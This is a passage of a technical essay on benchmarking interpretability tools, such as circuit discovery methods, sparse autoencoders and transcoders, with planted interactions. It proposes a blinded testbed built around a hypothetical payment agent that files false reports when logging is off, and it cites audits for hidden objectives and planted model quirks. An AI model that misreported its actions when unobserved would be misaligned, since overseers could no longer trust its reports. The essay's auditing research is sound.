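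One of the successful techniques could make some interactions, such as XOR, harder to find. It resamples the training examples and discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between resamples. The effect of an XOR input changes sign with the state of the other input, so the technique would tend to discard that input's edge.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) put 13 circuit discovery methods into one software library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. EAP-IG is fast and gives stable circuits, and one version of it had the best score on MIB's planted circuit. It should also handle simple OR gates, but the calculation above suggests that it can miss XOR.

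### What an edge score leaves out

A tool can get a high AUC for edges and still miss an interaction. Suppose a planted circuit has 20 edges, two of which lead into its only OR gate. If a tool ranks those two below every false edge and the other 18 above all of them, its AUC is 0.90 even though it missed the gate.

Even a perfect score shows only that the tool found the inputs. The toy AND, OR and ADDER gates have identical edges, so a tool could get an AUC of 1 on all three without indicating that only the AND and OR gates contain interactions. Most of these tools have no way to report the difference. Seth and colleagues' library, for example, stores a score for each component of a circuit but none for pairs. Chen and colleagues use labels that do distinguish the gates, but they checked them on GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the correct labels.

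## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders on planted computations

Circuit discovery tools choose among a network's existing parts, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders construct new parts, their learned features. A tester can therefore check both whether the tool recovers the features a model stores, which is a test of representation, and whether it recovers how the model combines them, which is a test of computation. Suppose the payment agent stores "log off" and "payee new" as two directions in one layer, and "both" as a direction in a later layer. SAEs trained on the two layers could find all three features without indicating that the model computes "both" as an AND of the other two.

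### Recovering planted features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations instead of activations from a neural network. Each activation was a sum of known features, with about 34 active at a time out of 16,384 that shared 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. The SAEs had room for only 4,096 features, because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer features than the model does.

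Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each SAE by treating its features as detectors for the planted features they most resembled. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a detector has few misses and few false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the planted features poorly. When the planted features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but learned worse features.

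Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a still larger gap between reconstruction and recovery in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and they gave each SAE the correct total number of features and average number of active ones. When some features were much rarer than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features, closely matched three of the 3,200.

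Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best F1 scores on SynthSAEBench, were among the three that did badly here. So an SAE that does well on one synthetic dataset may do badly on another.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs on real language models and compared them with SAEs in which some parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. For making targeted edits to the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own features, which is a good reason to use planted features even though they are artificial.

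### Whether the synthetic data contain interactions

The sanity-check data contain no interactions, because each activation is a sum of feature vectors and each feature is on or off independently of the others.

SynthSAEBench is less simple. Its activations are also sums, but the hierarchy affects the strength of each feature before the addition. The generator first draws a strength for the child feature, then sets it to zero if the parent is off and otherwise multiplies it by the parent's strength relative to its average:

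child's final strength = child's initial strength × parent's strength / parent's average strength

If we ignore the constant and the initial strengths are 0 or 1, this is AND. The data therefore contain interactions between initial strengths but none between final strengths. The payment agent's interaction likewise disappears when the list of features includes the result of the AND. SynthSAEBench compares SAE features only with the final features, so an SAE could get a perfect score without representing the hierarchy's rule.

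*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses logical combinations of planted features in its classification tasks rather than in the activations. One task is to tell from an SAE's features whether planted features 17 and 1,098 are both active. Chanin trained a classifier on up to 16 SAE features for each task. Across SAEs, the classifiers' accuracy on combinations had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the planted ones. For single features the correlation was 0.49, partly because almost every trained SAE scored above 99 percent on them.

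Combinations are thus useful for ranking SAEs, but it is the classifier that combines the features. It can compute AND or OR, though not XOR, by adding the two SAE features and comparing the total with a threshold. Its success is evidence that an SAE has recovered the individual inputs, but not that it has found an interaction between them.

### A transcoder that invents an interaction

Testing computation requires a known calculation between an input and an output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that replaces every input with its absolute value:

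yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on a single input, so no inputs interact. Olah trained a transcoder on inputs that were often zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1, and the transcoder recovered these ReLUs almost exactly.

He then repeated one input, p, throughout the training data. It has a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros everywhere else. Although p made up only 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature, which adds this to the output:

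p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the ReLU gives 1 when all three inputs are 1 and 0 when only two are. The transcoder has learned a three-way AND even though the inputs do not interact in the layer it replaces.

Memorising p can reduce the sparsity penalty, which discourages active features. Handling p correctly takes three ReLUs, but a single feature that memorises p can replace them. Olah found that such features form when the repetition of p and the penalty are together strong enough. The ordinary features for the three inputs also change to stay off when p appears.

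Suppose, for example, that the feature for x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2). It is still correct when x₁ alone is 1, and it is zero on p, where the memorising feature produces the output instead. But when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, the transcoder gives 0.5 for y₁ instead of 1. If such inputs are rare in the training data, this error adds little to the training loss.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, in which row i and column j show how quickly output i changes with input j. With λ = 1, the Jacobians at p for the first three inputs and outputs are:

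```
layer        transcoder
1 0 0        1 1 1
0 1 0        1 1 1
0 0 1        1 1 1
```

Both produce the right output at p, but in the transcoder every output depends on all three inputs. Jacobian matching adds to the training loss the sum of the squared differences between the tables, which is 6 here.

Calculating whole Jacobians would be too expensive for a large network, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector v and penalises the difference between the results:

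‖J(layer)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

If each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random, this equals 12 when the first three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, the same as the full comparison.

In the toy problem, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and notes that a transcoder might match the Jacobian artificially by adding features with large weights and very negative biases. These features would change the Jacobian but activate too weakly to incur much of a sparsity penalty.

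If superposition spreads a feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for that feature and nine weak ones for everything else. He regards the weak patterns as artefacts that a transcoder need not reproduce. Omitting them makes sense for a readable summary of the model, but shared neurons can create real interactions, which an auditor may want the tool to keep.

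### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Olah points out that a transcoder for a single layer can go only so far wrong, because it has to predict the network's actual values after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since its early features can also write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the danger on a small network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with each input equal to 1 for on and −1 for off. Its first layer has four neurons:

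e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum e + f is 1 if exactly one of a and b is on, and g + h is 1 if exactly one of c and d is on. The second layer computes the AND of these two sums. The table shows the network's values for one input, then for the same input with d turned off.

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
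|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(−1 + 1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with up to 32 features in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs, like a lookup table. Four of these features each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and write the correct values for both layers at once. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values.

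In the resulting graph, the inputs lead straight to the answer. Each of the four "yes" features is a four-way AND, so the graph shows four separate cases instead of two XORs feeding an AND. An auditor who read it would learn which inputs matter and what the network outputs, but would get the mechanism wrong. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also achieved perfect reconstruction but kept both steps. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the answer was yes.

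The network can't compute the answer when its second layer can't read e, f, g and h, so the account that includes this link is right. The cross-layer transcoder's graph omits the link and therefore gives no reason to expect that cutting it would matter.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

Transcoder training penalises active features, regardless of how many features the transcoder stores. This favours large lookup tables, as a count for the toy network shows.

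| Possible solution | Features stored | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of each of the five neurons | 5 | 1.25 |
| One first-layer feature for each input that turns on any neuron | 12 | 0.75 |

Each of the five neurons is on for four of the 16 inputs, so an average of 20/16 neurons are active per input. Only 12 inputs turn on any neuron, so a lookup table with one feature for each of those inputs averages 12/16 active features. The table needs no second-layer features, because a first-layer feature that is already active can also write the second layer's output.

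The trained transcoder averaged about two active features, so it matched neither of these solutions. The penalty favours a shortcut in principle, but it can't fully explain why training arrived at this one, since copying the neurons would have been sparser.

Some cross-layer transcoders are also trained with a penalty on the size of what their features write, but the usual penalty is smaller when one feature writes to several layers than when separate features do. It joins the vectors that a feature writes to different layers into one vector and penalizes that vector's length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers therefore has a penalty of √4 = 2, while four separate features would have a total penalty of 4.

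Penalizing each layer separately would remove this reduction in the penalty. The researchers consider this the most promising remedy but had not tested it. In an informal trial on the language model Qwen 3, a similar change made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. The researchers also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not short ones.

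### Objections to the toy example

One critic argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on values other than 1 and −1. For example, the network outputs 0.25 when a = 1, b = −1, c = 0.5 and d = −0.75, and the transcoder was never trained to reproduce that output. The researchers welcomed the suggested test but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs, since two networks could multiply numbers by different methods.

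As with the rival explanations of XOR, an engineer who wants to edit the network needs more than correct predictions. The toy transcoder fails for this purpose even on familiar inputs. If the engineer disabled e, the network's answer in the first row of the table would change from 1 to 0. The lookup table reads only a, b, c and d, so it would still give 1.

Another critic pointed out that one layer is enough to compute the whole function, so a one-layer explanation might be good enough. The researchers replied that this network uses two steps, and that a transcoder is supposed to show how the network solves the task. This reply is convincing for a network with hand-set weights. In a language model, however, several layers may build up the same feature together, in which case a single feature is the better description. Cross-layer transcoders exist for this reason. Cutting the link between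 the layers distinguishes the two cases, because it breaks the computation only if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also compared graphs of how Gemma-2-2B completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The ordinary transcoders' graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, whereas the cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be correct, because nobody knows how the model produces the word.

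### Learned neurons as an answer key

In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built a testbed that is closer to a real language model. It is a family of five-layer transformers trained on short children's stories, released in October 2026. Each MLP block in the main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their values for any token, so the block's output is exactly the sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. All 20 neurons they inspected responded to something recognisable, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

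They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these blocks, with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the block. For each neuron, they found the learned vector closest to the one that the neuron adds to the output. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The transcoder also scored higher in four variations with different sparsity rules or levels, so its advantage didn't depend on having the same form as the block.

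The SAE sees the output it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder has to predict it from the input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina suggest that the transcoder's harder task helps it. Many sets of vectors can reconstruct the output well, but fewer can also reproduce how it depends on the input.

This comparison measures how well the tools recover units, not interactions. The neurons came from training, so nobody planted a particular interaction in them. The vectors that determine when a neuron activates are the most relevant to interactions because they combine features from earlier layers. The transcoder matched these vectors less well, with an average similarity of 0.564, and an SAE that reads only the block's output has no equivalent vectors. A tester could use the known weights to calculate which earlier features interact in each neuron, then check whether the transcoder's features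 interact in the same way, but the study did not measure this.

### Adding products to an SAE

An ordinary SAE can only add features together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, extended the reconstruction with products of two and three features:

h ≈ bias + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are the vectors contributed by single features, pairs and triples. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary SAE. If only λ₃ is zero, the second difference for features 1 and 2, each with strength 1, is 2λ₂b₁₂, since the sum includes each pair in both orders. In one of the paper's examples, the features for "star" and "coffee" together contribute a vector representing Starbucks that neither contributes alone.

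With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE projects all the features onto a small number of shared directions, such as 64, and multiplies the results. For GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3 percent to the number of parameters.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models. Both reconstructed about equally well, but classifiers that used a single feature to recognise properties such as a text's language or topic did about 8 percent better on average with PolySAE. The improvement was largest on GPT-2 small and smaller on Gemma-2-2B. The strength of PolySAE's pair terms barely correlated with how often the two features occurred together (0.06), while the covariance between ordinary SAE features correlated strongly with it (0.82). This makes it unlikely that the pair terms merely record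 common combinations, but it doesn't show that they match anything the model computes.

A language model judged about 12 percent of 70,000 learned pairs to be highly interpretable as combinations of their two features. Koromilas and colleagues also used pairs to steer GPT-2 small towards a combined concept, and PolySAE worked better than an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. However, they steered by adding the two features' individual vectors, aᵢ + aⱼ, so the experiment suggests that PolySAE learned better individual features but did not test the product terms.

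None of these experiments used planted interactions, so they don't provide a detection rate or a count of false alarms. Anyone planting interactions would also have to decide what counts as correct, because an ordinary SAE can learn Starbucks as a separate feature and describe the same activations by addition alone. Both descriptions could fit perfectly without identifying the earlier step in which the model combined the two ideas.

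### Measuring interactions between SAE features

Features that add up in an activation can still interact in the layers that follow. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, introduced a measure of this in October 2026, called the SAE additivity residual (SAR). They calculate it for one prompt at a time:

1. They choose the 16 most active SAE features and remove a random subset of their contributions from the activation, leaving everything else in place.
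2. They run the rest of the model and record a number that describes its behaviour, such as its preference for the correct answer. They repeat this for 384 random subsets.
3. They use 256 of the results to estimate a separate effect for each feature, then predict the other 128 by adding the effects up.

The first-order residual is the share of variance that the additive prediction fails to explain. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the subsets are random and the best possible additive prediction is known, this share comes entirely from interactions. When each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, the residual is 1/3 if the model's behaviour is an AND of two SAE features and 1 if it is an XOR, matching the shares of variance calculated earlier.

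The typical residual was above zero in all 57 tested combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though often small. Adding an estimated effect for every pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 main combinations, and raised the average rank correlation with the true ranking from 0.978 to 0.996.

Pairs mattered more in a steering experiment, in which Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B while it answered exam questions. Including pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78, but 39 percent of the variance remained unexplained, either because larger groups of features interacted or because the estimates were inaccurate.

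The amount of interaction also depended on the choice of features. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same total and covered the same directions. In all 18 combinations, the mixtures interacted more than the SAE features. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.022 with SAE features and 0.120 with mixtures. This is evidence that SAE features describe the model's behaviour comparatively simply, but not that they are the features the model uses.

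The main experiments included a control without interactions, in which the behaviour was a linear function of the activation. As expected, the residual was zero apart from rounding error. The experiments did not include planted interactions of known size. Because of the proof, this matters less for measuring the total amount of interaction than for identifying the pairs responsible. The pairwise model estimates 137 coefficients from only 256 results, and planting a pair would show whether that pair's coefficient stands out from the rest.

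Ma and colleagues measured the model's behaviour directly. Measuring SAE features in the next layer instead can show interactions that the SAE itself creates. Suppose two earlier features each add 0.6 to a later feature's score, and a TopK SAE keeps only features that score above 1. The later feature's strength is 1.2 when both earlier features are active and 0 otherwise. Its second difference is therefore 1.2, even though the model only added the two contributions together.

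Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that this kind of switching is common. On five pairs of public TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Graphs that trace the influence of one feature on another are usually built as if this selection stayed the same. When Li recalculated the selection for one pair, the median error in the predicted feature strengths fell from 0.74 to 0.12. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form changed, because the features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activation than actually occurred in the model.

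## How to design a testbed for interactions

The design proposed below combines a planted interaction of adjustable strength, a matched model without the interaction, and tool users who don't know which model they are examining. None of the tests described so far has all three. The design is not an established standard, but most of its parts have precedents, many of them in genetics, where researchers plant interactions in simulated data to test their software.

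### What to vary

Geneticists call an interaction between gene variants epistasis. *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes* (Listopad, Renjith and Peng, 2026) tested eight methods on 56 simulated datasets with planted pairs of interacting variants. The table gives the percentage of planted pairs that each of four methods found. A dominant interaction requires at least one copy of each variant, while a recessive interaction requires two copies of each, which is much rarer.

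| Method | Dominant | Recessive | XOR | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMMA | 100 | 50 | 62 | 16 |
| EpiSNP | 25 | 67 | 6 | 0 |
| MIDESP | 20 | 0 | 44 | 45 |
| MDR | 48 | 42 | 72 | 50 |

REMMA would have looked perfect in a test with only dominant interactions, and EpiSNP would have ranked first in a test with only recessive ones. But the datasets also differed in how common the interactions were and how strong they were. About three people in 1,000 had a recessive combination, compared with 863 in 1,000 for XOR. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a method failed because of the interaction's type, rarity or strength. A testbed should let researchers vary each of these separately.

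| Factor | Suggested settings | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate type | AND, OR, XOR, additive | Tools that find one gate can miss another |
| Order | Two or three features | Candidate groups multiply and examples become rare |
| Main effects | None, moderate, large | They can reveal the features or imitate an interaction |
| Strength | Second difference of 1, 2, 4 or 8 logits | To find the weakest interaction a tool detects |
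| Co-occurrence | 100 to 100,000 times per million tokens | A tool can't learn from cases it never sees |
| Correlation | 0 to 0.9 | Correlated features are hard to tell apart |
| Superposition | More or fewer dimensions than features | Overlapping directions blur the features |
| Depth | Two to six layers | A tool may lose track of a feature between layers |
| Planting method | At least two | The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find |

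Higher-order interactions can be much harder to detect. Russ, Williams and colleagues (2022) used 1,560 simulated datasets in *Evaluating the detection ability of a range of epistasis detection methods*. Among interactions without main effects, the best method found 53.9 percent of those between two variants and 17.2 percent of those among three. Part of the drop may come from a larger search, since the datasets for pairs had 3.1 million possible pairs (from 2,500 variants) and those for triples had 20.7 million possible triples (from 500 variants).

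Main effects can make an interaction easier or harder to detect. In *GAMETES*, Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues (2012) introduced a program that generates interactions, such as XOR, that a method can detect only by considering all the participating variants together. They call this the worst case for detection. Yet Listopad and colleagues found that most of their methods did better without main effects. A method that tests every pair directly doesn't need main effects to lead it to the right features, and they may obscure the interaction. A tester can vary the interaction independently of the main effects by changing D in the formula given earlier while keeping m₁ and m₂ fixed.

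Features occur together much less often as they become rarer. In a million tokens, two independent features that are each active on 1 percent of tokens occur together about 100 times, and three such features occur together about once. A sample of that size has a 37 percent chance of containing no token with all three. The rarest features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench data have a base rate of 0.05 percent, so two of them would occur together about once in four million tokens if they were independent.

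Correlation changes how often features are on together. If two features that are each on for 1 percent of tokens have a correlation of 0.1, they are on together about 1,090 times per million tokens instead of 100. A tester who raised the correlation and saw better detection couldn't tell whether the correlation or the extra examples had helped. One remedy is to also test independent features that are each on for 3.3 percent of tokens, since they are on together equally often. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025) proposes synthetic data with correlations from 0 to 0.9 within each group of features, along with shifts in the correlations to test whether a tool's findings hold up.

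Correlation with a feature missing from the tool's data may also create a false interaction. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025) describe how in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*. Suppose the output depends only on z, and z happens to be on exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both on. A method with data on x₁ and x₂ but not on z will report an AND. An earlier genetics study, since retracted, reported 30 interactions that replicated in two further datasets. None remained significant when other researchers used more complete genetic data and adjusted for the strongest single variant. The same error can occur with an SAE that has no feature for z. A testbed should therefore include additive models with a feature like z that is missing from the tool's list.

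Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer a convenient measure of superposition, the average of each feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature. In their standard data, it is about 0.15. To vary depth, testers can hold a program fixed while changing the network around it, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* shows. The paper's networks have two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048.

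The planting method may matter as much as the interaction. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in these models but only 16.3 percent in models trained on their outputs. The training method that made quirks easiest to identify also varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

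Changing one factor at a time from a standard model would repeat the payment auditor's mistake by missing effects that depend on more than one factor. For example, superposition might hide only weak interactions, or depth might matter only for XOR. With two settings for each of the eight factors besides gate type, there are 256 combinations per gate. A fractional factorial design, a standard statistical method, needs only 64 of them to estimate the effect of each factor and the interaction between each pair, provided that interactions among three or more factors are small.

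### Controls, seeds and blinding

Every planted model needs a control with the same main effects and no interaction, because additive effects can look like interactions. The match depends on how often the features occur. If two independent features are each on with probability p and their AND raises the output by D, the average effect of each is pD. The matched control is

pD·x₁ + pD·x₂ − p²D

With D = 8, each feature adds 4 when p is 1/2 but only 0.08 when p is 1 percent, so a control built for balanced inputs is wrong for rare ones.

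A testbed also needs models with nothing planted in them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a language model acting as an auditor read answers from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It correctly reported no hidden quirk in only 49 percent of trials with one prompt and 53 percent with another. Its main wrong answer was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit most models, so a scoring rule should give no credit for descriptions that general.

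Training each plant with several seeds shows whether a result depends on chance in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds, as did Oh. Szablewski and colleagues trained one family of models with three different orderings of the data and found that the ordering mattered much less than the training method. Three seeds of one plant are therefore not three independent tests. If the results for different seeds of the same plant have a correlation of 0.5, 10 plants with three seeds each give about as much information as 15 independent plants with one seed each.

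Tool users should not know what the tester planted. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier auditing game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective without knowing it beforehand. Szablewski and colleagues used one language model to interpret the tool's output without knowing the planted quirk, and a second, which knew the quirk, to grade the interpretation.

Blinding can fail when the people who set up an audit know what was planted. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the auditor didn't know the quirks, but the researchers used their own knowledge of them to pick the saved version of each model that confessed most often. This probably made the auditor's task easier. Testers should choose versions, layers and thresholds on separate practice models and then leave them unchanged.

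Finally, the tester should score features, interactions and form separately.

### How many pairs and how many plants

The 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench form 134,209,536 pairs. A tool that wrongly reports one non-interacting pair in a million would make about 134 false reports. Even if it also found all 30 planted interactions, fewer than one in five of its reports would be right. To keep the chance of even one false report below 5 percent, the tool would need a false report rate below about one in 2.7 billion pairs. The same features form 733 billion triples, so one false report per million triples would produce about 733,000 false reports.

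Listopad and colleagues set stricter thresholds for datasets with more pairs when a method allowed it. Even so, all but one of the methods had F1 scores below 0.05 for most types of interaction, mainly because of false alarms. Strict thresholds reduce false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by systematic errors such as mistaking correlated variants for the planted ones. Testers therefore have to measure the false alarm rate instead of relying on a tool's stated threshold.

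Measuring a detection rate precisely requires many planted interactions. If a tool finds all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a tool with that miss rate has a 5 percent chance of finding 30 in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the miss rate is below 5 percent takes 59 planted interactions without a miss, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299. These numbers apply separately to each kind of interaction. If the 30 consist of ten ANDs, ten ORs and ten XORs, the miss rate for XOR could still be as high as 26 percent even if the tool finds all of them.

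### A blind test with twelve negative cases

*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test that shows how little one can conclude from a small sample, though it studied how information travels through a network rather than interactions. The researchers trained six-layer transformers with four known designs. In the Shared design, all the information passes through one bottleneck. In the Local design, each route has its own channel. The Mixture design chooses between shared and local routes, and the Distributed design spreads the information over many components.

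Their method then had to identify the design of each of 16 held-out models, four of each kind, from the models' internal values and responses. It got 14 right. The most important error was labeling a model of another design as Shared, because the study's main claim was that real language models use a shared channel. This happened with one of the 12 models that weren't Shared, a false alarm rate of 8.3 percent. Ma, Luo and colleagues had set a target of less than 5 percent and reported only partly meeting this criterion.

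One error in 12 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 38.5 percent, so the method could be well within the target or give a false alarm in more than a third of cases. A method with a true rate of exactly 5 percent would make at least one error in 12 about 46 percent of the time, so the result isn't strong evidence that the method missed the target. The test also couldn't have shown that the method met the target, because even with no errors, the true rate could have been as high as 22 percent. With one error, the tester would need at least 93 negative cases to show that the rate was below 5 percent.

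The method made both of its errors on Local models, labelling one Shared and the other Mixture. It may therefore be reliable for the other three designs and poor for Local, but four models are too few to tell. Combining results for easy and hard gates in a testbed for interactions could similarly hide poor performance on the hard ones.

### A worked testbed

The payment agent can serve as a small testbed for the three gates and their controls while holding the other factors fixed. Each input is a payment record with ten yes-or-no fields, such as whether the log is off, whether the payee is new and whether the payment is in a foreign currency. The output is the logit for a false report. There are only 1,024 possible records, so the tester can run each model on all of them and calculate every interaction exactly.

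For each plant, the tester picks two of the ten fields at random and gives them the target logits below. The main effects are calculated assuming that each field is on in half the records.

| Variant | Neither on | One on | Both on | Main effect of each | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Control for AND | −6 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| OR | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −8 |
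| Control for OR | −2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| XOR | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −8 |
| Control for XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR has smaller logits so that all three interactions are equally strong. In every model, two more fields each add 1/2 to the logit when on and subtract 1/2 when off. They don't interact with anything, so any interaction a tool reports for them is false. The other six fields have no effect.

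The control for AND is the additive model −6 + 4x₁ + 4x₂ discussed earlier, which has an interaction in its probabilities but not in its logits. The answer key therefore has to be defined for logits, and a tool that analyzes probabilities would need a separate key.

To plant the mechanism, the tester trains four-layer transformers on the target logits with the strict interchange method of Gupta and colleagues. Attention heads bring the two fields to the last token, and a chosen MLP block computes their joint effect. In a control, the same block adds the two fields' separate effects instead. A planted model and its control therefore have the same circuit, so a tool can't distinguish them by listing connections. The XOR controls are an exception because the two fields have no effect in them.

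The ten fields form 45 pairs, so each of the 30 plants per gate can use a different pair. Adding one control for each plant brings the total to 180 models, and training each with three seeds brings it to 540. This is feasible, since Zhong and colleagues trained 720 language models for their test. The tester calculates the main scores from the first seed only, to keep the 30 plants independent, and uses the other two seeds to see how much the results vary.

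### Checking that planting worked

The tester makes these checks before running any tool, and replaces every model that fails one:

1. On all 1,024 records, the model's logit is within 0.1 of its target. Every second difference is then within 0.4 of the intended value, so the planted interaction is between 7.6 and 8.4 in size and no other pair exceeds 0.4.
2. Swapping in the value of either field from another record changes the output as the program predicts, also to within 0.1.
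3. Swapping components outside the circuit, both one at a time and in random halves, changes the output by no more than 0.1.
4. The main effects in each planted model and its control differ by no more than 0.2.

The tester should report how many planting attempts failed, because a gate that is hard to plant may end up only in unusual networks. Compiling one example of each gate with Tracr is also useful, because a tool that misses an interaction even in a compiled model may have a software error or an unsuitable setting.

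### Running and scoring the tools

Five methods would cover the main approaches:

- an estimate of the Shapley interaction index from 100 runs of the model, since a tool allowed all 1,024 could simply calculate the answer
- edge attribution patching in both directions, with the denoising effect subtracted from the noising effect so that XOR doesn't cancel
- an SAE, with a test of whether removing pairs of its features has more than an additive effect
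- a transcoder for each MLP block
- a deliberately naive method that multiplies the main effects of each pair of fields and reports the pair with the largest product.

The users first receive 12 practice models with answers, two for each row of the table of variants, and choose their settings. They then receive the test models in random order, without being told how many contain an interaction. For each model, they list the fields that affect the output, any pairs that interact, and the logits they predict for the four combinations of each reported pair.

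A script compares these lists with the answer key. For features, it counts the influential and irrelevant fields that the user named. For interactions, it counts the models with a planted interaction for which the user reported the right pair, the wrong pairs reported alongside it, and the controls for which the user reported any pair. For the interaction's form, it checks whether the predicted logits give a second difference with the right sign and within 25 percent of the true size. If a tool is also meant to describe the model's internal steps, its user predicts the results of 20 swaps, and any description that leads to correct predictions gets full marks.

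### What counts as failure

The tester sets the pass mark for each gate separately and in advance. A tool passes the test of reporting interactions if it finds all 30 planted pairs and reports no interaction in any of the 30 controls. That result shows, with 95 percent confidence for each rate, that the tool misses fewer than 10 percent of planted pairs and raises false alarms in fewer than 10 percent of controls. The tool fails if it misses seven or more planted pairs or reports an interaction in seven or more controls. A tool with a true error rate of 10 percent would make seven or more errors in 30 cases less than 3 percent of the time. Any result in between is undecided, and the tester needs more models to settle it.

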